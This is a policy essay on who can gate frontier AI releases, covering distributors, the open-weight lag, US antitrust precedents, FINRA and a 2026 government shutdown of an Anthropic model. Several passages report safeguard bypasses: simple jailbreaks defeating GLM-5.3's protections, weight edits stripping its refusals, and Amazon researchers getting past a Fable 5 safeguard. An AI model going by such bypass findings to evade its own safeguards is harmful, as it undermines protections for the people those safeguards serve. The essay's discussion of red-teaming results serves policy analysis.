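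### Can the sales channels hold back everyone else?

A lab that waits can't hold back its competitors' models, but the companies that distribute those models could. A cloud company, for example, could require an outside review before listing a model. That would matter most to a developer without its own sales force, since a big lab can sell to the same customers directly. Google would also look inconsistent if it refused a rival's model for being rushed, because it released four of its own in seven weeks.

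App stores have even less control over businesses, because most businesses connect their own software to a model without installing an app. A repository such as Hugging Face can do more than an app store to block open-weight models, but the developer can still put the file on its own website.

The bigger problem with relying on distributors is that they also have commercial reasons to refuse. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. OpenAI then announced on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

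Here the lab itself refused, because of a change of owner rather than a new danger in the models. OpenAI may have had good business reasons not to supply a competitor. But for a programmer, the model disappears from the menu just as it would if the lab had withdrawn it for safety reasons. If OpenAI later refused a SpaceX company on safety grounds, SpaceX would have an obvious reason not to believe it.

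Some refusals serve several purposes. One of the nine decisions Amodei listed in October was to turn away Chinese-controlled companies. This cost Anthropic sales and may have reduced the risk of misuse, but it also kept its models from the customers of some competitors. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai looks for the commercial interests and political considerations behind the company's safety positions more generally. Such motives are hard for outsiders to separate, and perhaps for people inside the company too.

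Hugging Face now has a similar conflict of interest. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it was buying the repository for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face* (2026). People who download models need chips to run them on, so Nvidia gains when open-weight models spread and has little reason to remove a popular one, even if it is risky. If Nvidia removed a Chinese model that ran well on Huawei's chips, many people would suspect it of protecting its sales.

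The promise to keep Hugging Face open reassures developers who feared that Nvidia would favour its partners. But the more open the repository stays, the less it can block unsafe models.

A company's refusal on safety grounds is easier to believe when the company gives something up by refusing. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos, so its decision was more convincing than a cloud company's refusal of a competitor's product would be. Distributors could make their refusals more credible by publishing the rule before any dispute and applying it to their own models. Browser makers do something like this, since outsiders can read the record before a certificate issuer is removed from the trusted list.

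### How soon does an open-weight model catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. It places models on a common scale that combines many tests, then measures how long open-weight models take to match a score that a closed model reached first. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute's figure is more useful for judging restrictions like the one on Mythos, because a model can match the frontier on general tests and still be poor at hacking.

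The best-documented case since then falls within both estimates. In August, China's Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested whether it could exploit security holes in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. The difference could easily be due to chance.

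GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting from February, when Anthropic first had the model, the gap was six months. From June, when the public could first use a Mythos-class model, it was only two. (Nobody outside Zhipu knows when it finished training GLM-5.3, so the February comparison mixes one company's private date with another's public one.)

Anthropic has an interest in making a Chinese competitor's model look dangerous, but CAISI, the US government's testing office, had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier. Two models that score equally on one set of tests may still differ on other tasks.

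GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Users can also alter the weights to remove most of the model's tendency to refuse, and a version Anthropic altered this way still did most normal tasks well.

Using such a model can be cheap. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack. The attack took eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

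Amodei gives a longer estimate, saying American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He may be counting unreleased models, while Epoch AI's comparison relies on models it can test. He is also arguing for a slowdown, which seems less risky if the lead is long.

### How much of the lead does a wait use up?

If the lead is four months, the 30-day review that Demis Hassabis proposed would take up a quarter of it. Amodei wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, which would take up half to three quarters of the lead. The table repeats the calculation for longer leads, counting each month as 30 days.

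| Wait | Share of a 4-month lead | Of a 7-month lead | Of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 30 days (Hassabis's review) | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's training delay) | 35% | 20% | 12% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 50% | 29% | 17% |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 75% | 43% | 25% |
| Four months (Mythos, February to June) | 100% | 57% | 33% |

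These percentages are rough, and most are probably too high. A 30-day review doesn't always delay a release by 30 days, because the big labs already test their models before release and an outside body could do much of its work at the same time. A review that found nothing wrong might add only a week or two.

Amodei's proposed wait also restricts research, not sales. The lab could still sell the new model, and could keep using the old one for research. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast. A wait of W days then costs the lab

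W × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress at the new speed. If s is 1.2, a 90-day wait costs 15 days, which is about an eighth of a four-month lead. If s is 2, it costs 45 days. So the rule is cheap while AI helps only a little with AI research, and gets expensive as AI comes closer to improving itself, which is when Amodei most wants labs to slow down. A voluntary version would come under the most pressure at the same point.

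How much ground a lab loses by waiting also depends on who else waits. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all waited 90 days, none would lose ground to the others, and only developers outside the rule would catch up. If Anthropic waited alone, it could fall behind its American rivals, which are closer to it than the open-weight developers are. The table leaves this out, so it may understate how much ground a lab would lose by waiting before its rivals do.

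Holding a model back may also slow the developers who are behind, because they learn from the leading models, for example by training on those models' answers. In that case, the lead shrinks by less than the length of the wait. But a leading lab that waits at every generation loses some of its lead each time, and might eventually have none left.

### Is it safer to publish?

According to TechCentral, Zhipu founder Tang Jie argues that security comes from broad access, not from technological barriers. There is a reasonable case for this, since a small software project or a hospital was unlikely to be among Anthropic's forty partners but can download GLM-5.3 and search its own systems for vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

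Openness also protects users from gatekeepers. When Washington forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, customers abroad lost the model too, whereas someone with a copy of GLM-5.3 can keep running it. South Africa's TechCentral complains that under Hassabis's plan no African government would have a say in which models reach its market. Countries without a say may take an American promise to release models carefully to mean that Americans will decide for them.

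Chinese labs also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights, since foreign customers can then use the models without trusting a Chinese company with their data.

The main argument against publishing a model is that attackers get it on the same day as defenders and usually need less time to use it. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write patches and get everyone to install them, which can take months in a hospital or a power station.

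A short delay can therefore be useful even though it can't keep the ability secret for long. Mythos Preview's partners had about four months between its announcement and the release of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 couldn't help anyone exploit the holes that the partners found and closed in that time. But 10,000 is the number of holes found, and a hole stays dangerous until the owners of the affected computers install the repair. To judge whether the delay worked, a reader would need to know how many owners had done so by August.

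The argument for delay is weaker for harms that defenders can't prevent in a few months. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a country can't develop and distribute a vaccine against a new virus that quickly. A four-month head start on a model that could help design such a virus would help defenders much less than it would with software flaws.

Labs also have to delay each new generation, since a more capable model will find security holes that the last one missed. Delay works only while the leading labs are willing to wait. If an open-weight developer were the first to reach a dangerous ability, defenders would get no head start.

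## Does competition law allow an industry-run gate?

American competition law gives AI labs a fair amount of freedom to share warnings and write common tests. They have much less freedom to cut off a lab that fails those tests, or to agree that they will all slow down. A gate needs the power to shut somebody out, and courts are most suspicious of competitors who use that power together. (The rulings that finished off the Motion Picture Patents Company and separated the studios from their cinemas applied the same law.)

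### How courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering their effects or the firms' reasons. The standard examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output. Some group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, are also illegal per se.

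Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for instance by improving a product or telling buyers more about it.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

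The law firm Holland & Knight calls the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason decisive for any deal to slow AI down. Companies can't defend a per se illegal agreement by pointing to its benefits, but defendants win most cases under the rule of reason.

Both tests apply only to agreements. A company acting alone can usually choose whom to deal with, unless it is protecting a monopoly. Anthropic could therefore extend the pause it announced in November indefinitely without breaking Section 1.

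### Six Supreme Court cases

The dress designers in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) wanted to stop other firms from copying their work. Neither patents nor copyright protected their designs, so they formed a guild and refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, held trials and heard appeals. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, and the members sold over 60% of women's garments in the higher price range. The Court ruled against the Guild and said it didn't matter whether copying was wrong. It also objected to a private group acting as "an extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. The Guild was an effective gate because it detected copies well and its boycott hurt shops, but these same features made it easy to challenge under competition law.

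*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is the nearest precedent for a gate at the data centre. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal to those it approved. Radiant said that the association had twice refused its burner the seal, under tests influenced by Radiant's competitors, although the burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. It also said that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas to anyone who used the burner. The Court held that such a refusal, if Radiant could prove it, was illegal per se. The arrangement that would give AI's planned standards body some force is similar, with data centres refusing computing power to developers who lack an auditor's certificate.

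In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who wasn't a member, and wouldn't tell him why. The Supreme Court said this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Federal law made the exchange responsible for policing its members, which might have excused the order, but nothing in that law justified punishing Silver without notice, reasons or a hearing.

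The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 without deciding whether it was true. The justices held that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, even under the rule of reason. An industry that believes competition is harmful has to ask Congress for an exception.

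The Supreme Court made boycotts somewhat easier to defend in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them without a hearing. The Court refused to call the expulsion illegal per se, because the shop hadn't shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed in order to compete. The lack of a hearing wasn't enough to make the expulsion illegal either.

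The last case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), concerned a vote by a private association whose electrical code many American states and cities adopted as law. In 1980 the association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 to 390. The steel-pipe makers hadn't broken the association's rules, but the Court upheld a verdict against the largest of them, Allied Tube, with damages of $3.8 million before tripling. The justices accepted that private safety standards can help buyers and should be judged under the rule of reason, but only if the process keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

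Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the less an excluded firm needs what a group controls, the safer the group is in court. This means that the more effective an industry-run AI gate is, the harder it is to defend. An expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would be fairly easy to defend, since xAI has managed without being a member. A joint refusal by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to rent out chips would be much harder to defend, because it might keep a firm from getting the compute it needs.

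### How an advertising rule ended the television code

The National Association of Broadcasters had a code for American television from 1952. It covered taste and decency in programmes and limited advertising. Stations that followed it could display a seal.

In 1979 the Justice Department sued over the advertising rules. One rule stopped companies from promoting two unrelated products in an advertisement shorter than a minute. This increased demand for the stations' airtime, because a small company that could have fitted both products into 30 seconds had to buy more. In March 1982 a federal judge ruled that the rule was illegal per se. The association suspended its advertising rules, settled the case, and by early 1983 had dropped the whole code, including the programme standards that the government hadn't challenged.

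The lawsuit probably wasn't the only cause. A 1976 ruling against government pressure on stations to keep the early evening suitable for families had already weakened the programme rules. But the code had lasted about thirty years, and it ended because one clause protected its members' income. An AI standards body could run the same risk if, for example, it limited how much labs may discount their models.

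### Four AI arrangements

The ratings below are judgements, since no court has yet ruled on any of the four.

| Arrangement | Nearest precedent | Likely test | Legal risk | Effect on a lab that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Official advice on cyber threats, 2014 | Rule of reason | Low | None |
| Common safety tests | *Allied Tube* | Rule of reason, if the process is fair | Low to moderate | Bad publicity |
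| Jointly refusing compute or distribution | *Radiant Burners* | Quite possibly per se | High | Could stop it |
| Agreeing to slow development | *Professional Engineers* | Probably per se | Highest | None, unless combined with a refusal |

**Threat information.** In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A legal analysis published by Mondaq describes that statement as a useful model for sharing incident reports and flaws in AI models. The labs would have to avoid discussing prices, customers and business plans. This can be hard, because a lab that warns its competitors about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also tells them roughly how good the model is and perhaps when it will be ready.

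**Common tests.** Competition law probably allows labs to agree on how to measure a model's ability to hack, provided that experts without a stake in the result have real influence, outsiders can comment, and a lab that fails can appeal. SAFA, the planned standards body, would be easier to defend if it also left each lab free to release a model that had failed, but this would make it a weaker gate.

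The safest way to refuse compute or distribution is for companies to share the rules but each decide alone whom to refuse, as browser makers do with certificates. A cloud company could announce that it will rent large amounts of compute only to labs with a recognised audit, and leave its competitors to decide for themselves whether to do the same.

If several cloud providers adopted the same rule within a month, a court might infer that they had agreed on it. Judges look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone, such as turning away a profitable customer. Refusals that lose a company money are the most convincing as safety measures, but they also look the most like a conspiracy.

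**Slowing down.** An agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like an agreement to restrict output. Amodei's proposal could use checkpoints that require a lab to complete certain safety work before going further once its model shows a certain ability. Holland & Knight think the wording would matter, because a promise to develop more slowly together would look far worse to a court than a joint investment in safety research that left each lab to set its own timetable. But a careful lawyer wouldn't rely on the wording if everyone understood that the research was meant to slow them all down.

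*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body of AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Courts have sometimes been more lenient toward professional standards that correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work, and that don't directly affect price or output. The paper claims only that the engineers would have a respectable argument for the rule of reason, not that they would win. The output condition is the hardest to meet, since the ban would be meant to stop some models from being built. Labs could also get around the ban by hiring engineers who hadn't joined.

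### What the research law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, gives joint projects some protection. Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who wins a private lawsuit over the project gets only actual damages instead of triple damages.

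Suppose that ten million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a jury decides that an agreement between labs made those subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. The damages are

10 million × $20 × 12 × 0.05 = $120 million.

Under ordinary antitrust law, the court would triple the $120 million in damages to $360 million and could make any one of the labs pay all of it. If the Act applied, damages would stay at $120 million.

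The Act probably wouldn't apply to a slowdown. With narrow exceptions, it excludes agreements about what the partners sell or what other research they do, which is what a slowdown would restrict. A joint laboratory for testing models would fit the Act much better.

Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that write standards, if the organisations are open, balance the interests involved and let people appeal. That could help SAFA, but the limit on damages protects the organisation, not the companies that take part in it, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they did through SAFA. Holland & Knight call the protection partial and recommend involving the government.

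### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei said it would help if the US government mediated discussions between labs, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a bigger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The two descriptions may reflect different companies or different stages of the discussion. The difference in scope matters because a waiver for conversations wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement that came out of them.

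Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said at an event in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor, Lina Khan, disagrees with him on many issues, but she also thought existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the labs didn't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law already allowed legitimate cooperation on safety.

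The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of its antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was considering new guidance, according to Mondaq. Labs can also ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue over a plan a company describes. The department and the FTC had been updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors since before the dispute, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The previous guidelines date from 2000.

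Guidance would help with the regulators, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. A judge may find the guidance persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. A lab would need an act of Congress for firmer protection.

The business lobby isn't pushing hard for an antitrust exemption. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in November, most opposed an exemption and many wanted guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One panellist asked for prompt replies to requests for review letters. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he sets out several existing routes. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

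Most of these people seem to be right about information sharing and tests, much of which existing law allows. Their answer is less useful for a joint slowdown or a joint refusal of compute, because a lab that asked about either under existing law might well be told it was illegal.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay and before any guidance had been issued, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want triple damages, an order stopping the agreement, and permission to represent other subscribers across the country.

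Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements. It contains no internal emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that by discussing the legal risk and going ahead anyway, the companies showed they knew they were coordinating.

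The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they accept the need to slow down, but call the joint approach a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility. Conceding this is sensible, because after *Professional Engineers* good motives wouldn't protect the labs. The complaint says that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Court told the engineers.

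The plaintiffs' main difficulty will probably be proving that the companies agreed to slow down. Praising an essay isn't obviously a promise to do what it recommends, and the cooperation Lehane described could have been about a standards body. The companies' later actions don't look much like a slowdown pact either, since Google kept releasing models and no other lab committed to joining Anthropic's pause in November. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their chatbots would otherwise have been, which is hard to put a price on.

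The case appears to be at an early stage, with no ruling as of early December. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, mentions a new lawsuit over an alleged slowdown but no decision in it. Even if the labs win, they have learned that publicly discussing a slowdown can bring a lawsuit within a week. Their lawyers may now advise them to say less, which would make it harder for outsiders to see what the labs are planning.

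### Would safety rules shut out smaller rivals?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to leaving safety to a small group of Silicon Valley companies. He told an investment summit that Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules should raise red flags (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He accepts that the risks are real, but wants the public and governments to decide what to do after consulting the industry. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the AI giants "want cartel-like policy" (Information Age, 2026, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*). Some American lawmakers also worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the biggest companies, PYMNTS reports.

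Safety rules can hurt small firms even if nobody intends it. A $10 million audit would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Large labs could also write the tests to suit themselves, much as the steel-pipe makers used a safety code to keep out plastic. One of the Chamber's panellists points to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

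Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere sells to some of the same customers. His complaint also applies much less to rules that exempt small developers, as Demis Hassabis's plan would. Under such rules, a firm with modest models would face no audit, although it might face one as soon as it became a serious competitor.

### Is preventing a catastrophe good for competition?

Defenders of cooperation can argue that it helps competition. Buyers can't easily tell whether a model is safe, so a lab that spends more on safety may not be able to charge more for it. A trusted common test would let buyers compare models and give labs a reason to compete on safety. This is a good argument at the second step of the rule of reason, and it supports tests and published results.

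It gives less support to a slowdown. The argument there is that a disaster could kill a great many people and destroy the market, so preventing one must be good for competition in the long run. But most of the people protected wouldn't be the labs' customers, and antitrust courts mainly ask what happens to competition in the market concerned. The engineers also said that they were saving lives. One of the Chamber's panellists thinks their case probably rules out weighing safety benefits against lost competition, and adds that regulators have neither the authority nor the expertise to do so.

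The labs could reply that the engineers' ban on price competition was a very indirect way to prevent collapsing buildings, while slowing AI development would act directly on the danger. Amodei could also say that no lab can safely wait alone. In a July statement, leading labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Kanter and the plaintiffs in *Buist* would answer that each lab can still choose to be careful, and they could cite Anthropic's own pause as an example.

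A judge who believed the warnings about AI might find a way to allow a narrow agreement. But the labs would be asking the judge to decide how dangerous AI is, which experts haven't settled. They would also risk triple damages if the judge disagreed with them, so they have good reason to want Congress to decide first.

### The German carmakers

European law allows some agreements that benefit consumers, but regulators have punished companies for cooperating on technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a cartel with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing it.

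The three carmakers had held technical meetings for years about cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. They also assured one another that they wouldn't compete to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The case led to the European Commission's first cartel decision based only on cooperation over technical development, with no price fixing. American carmakers had faced a similar accusation in 1969 over equipment to reduce smog, and settled.

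The carmakers agreed to do less for public health, whereas the AI labs say they want to do more, so a European court might treat the labs more leniently. But the decision shows that firms can form a cartel without discussing prices, by agreeing on how fast or how far to develop a technology.

The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including a common design for the tank's filler opening and joint work on software. AI labs could probably share testing tools on similar grounds. They should be more careful with the minimum internal standards due under the White House Accord. If they agreed on how little testing was enough and promised not to do more, they would repeat the carmakers' mistake.

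## Does government backing make a gate last longer?

Government backing seems to make a gate last longer. Almost ninety years ago, Congress gave American stockbrokers a private body that could write binding rules and shut out firms that broke them, which is roughly what some AI labs now want. That body's successor, FINRA, still has this power. But government backing also lets the government overrule the gatekeeper, as suddenly happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

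### How brokers got a gate with legal force

Brokers policed themselves long before the government took part. The New York Stock Exchange grew from an agreement that 24 brokers signed in 1792. Courts treated exchanges much like private clubs and usually let them expel members as they saw fit, according to FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), a Supreme Court filing. After the crash of 1929, Congress put the exchanges under a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

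Many brokers traded outside the exchanges, though. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations under the SEC's supervision, partly because senators feared that policing them directly would require a much bigger SEC. In 1939 the SEC approved the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which had grown out of a trade group founded in 1912.

Brokers didn't have to join the NASD, but the Maloney Act gave them a strong reason to. The association could forbid its members to offer outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other, so outsiders paid the same prices as the public. Without the Act, competitors who agreed to do this would have risked an antitrust suit. Brokers could still stay out and be supervised only by the SEC until 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory. Lawmakers thought it would cost too much to bring the SEC's direct supervision up to the NASD's standard.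 In 2007 the NASD combined its regulatory work with the New York Stock Exchange's and became FINRA.

FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can rewrite or delete them. FINRA's staff inspect firms, and its panels can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

| What FINRA has | What a voluntary AI body would have |
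|---|---|
| Every broker must belong | Labs can stay out or leave |
| Rules with the force of law | Promises that members can break |
| Power to end a firm's business, subject to SEC review | Power to expel a lab, which can keep releasing models |
| Appeals to the SEC and the courts | Whatever appeal the founders agree on |
| Antitrust protection for rules the SEC supervises | Members risk triple damages |
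| Industry money to hire experts | The same, for as long as members choose to pay |

Compulsory membership probably matters most. Since 1983, a broker that loses its membership has had no alternative, so the gate has been binding for about 43 years. The NASD's first 44 years count for less because brokers could trade without joining.

### What the brokers' gate missed

In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the market the NASD owned and supervised, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more in many shares. With a gap of 25 cents instead of 12.5, the buyer and seller of 1,000 shares together lost an extra $125 to the dealer. Thomas recounts that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

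Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran an enormous fraud until 2008 while his firm was a member of the brokers' own regulator. That regulator, FINRA, then set up an office for whistleblowers. The SEC had missed the fraud too, so a government regulator alone might have done no better. Thomas expects an AI body to catch such misconduct more easily, since it would watch perhaps a dozen members instead of thousands.

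FINRA can also be very slow. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes how FINRA took four years to investigate Frank Black, a broker in North Carolina, and impose more than $70,000 in sanctions. Black waited another four years for the SEC to decide his appeal, and two more while FINRA and the SEC went over part of the case again. The Alliance is campaigning against FINRA's powers, but by its own account of the dates, much of the delay was on the government's side.

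### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A FINRA panel barred the firm in March 2022 and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and to stop the misconduct. Alpine sued in October 2022. In April 2023 FINRA alleged that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times and began a faster procedure to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

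Alpine Securities' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) calls FINRA a "nominally private corporation" that acts as a government agency, and argues that it is unconstitutional whether it counts as public or private. If FINRA is part of the government, the president should have some control over who runs it, and if it is private, Congress can't give it government power without close supervision, a principle lawyers call private nondelegation.

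The federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed in November 2024 and stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, explains that a broker forced to close can't undo the damage by winning later. FINRA changed its rules so that fast expulsions now wait for SEC review. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge.

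On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's case. She sided with FINRA on seven of the eight claims and found she had no jurisdiction over the other, which concerned jury trials. Howell considered FINRA a private body and stressed that the SEC can review nearly everything it does. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that one of Alpine's lawyers said Alpine would appeal.

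Other brokers are still challenging FINRA in court. In June another appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a firm owner who had never registered, but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, 2026, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's fines (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). FINRA will probably survive these cases, though it might lose some of its power to punish firms without going to court.

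These rulings would also limit a private gatekeeper for AI. Courts accept a private gatekeeper with legal force largely because the government can overrule it, so Congress probably couldn't make one fully independent of the administration in office. The appeals court also worried about a step the broker couldn't reverse. In AI, publishing a model's weights is the irreversible step, so a gatekeeper would have to be able to block a release during an appeal. Courts haven't said whether a private body could do that.

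### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary system in which labs would give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. The system didn't exist yet when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

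Researchers at Amazon found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

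Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Every model it tried could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this case, but the order gave no technical reasons, so outsiders had little to compare with the company's account.

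Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days before the order, returned on 1 July after about 19 days offline.

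Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks "proactively" and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic also offered officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It described some of this as an extension of existing work, but it wasn't in a strong position to refuse while its best products were off the market.

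OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was approving customers one at a time. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. By the end of July, informal talks had ended that restriction too.

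Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". A normal licence comes with published criteria and a right of appeal. Without them, a lab can't tell what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't check whether officials are treating labs alike. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, which made it easier to suspect the government of other motives. Amazon's report could still explain the order on its own.

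The shutdown pushed companies towards a common rule. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. But nothing obliges the government to follow the scale. According to TechCentral, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against any inconvenient lab.

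### Who should be able to block a model?

The main American proposals give the final decision to different people.

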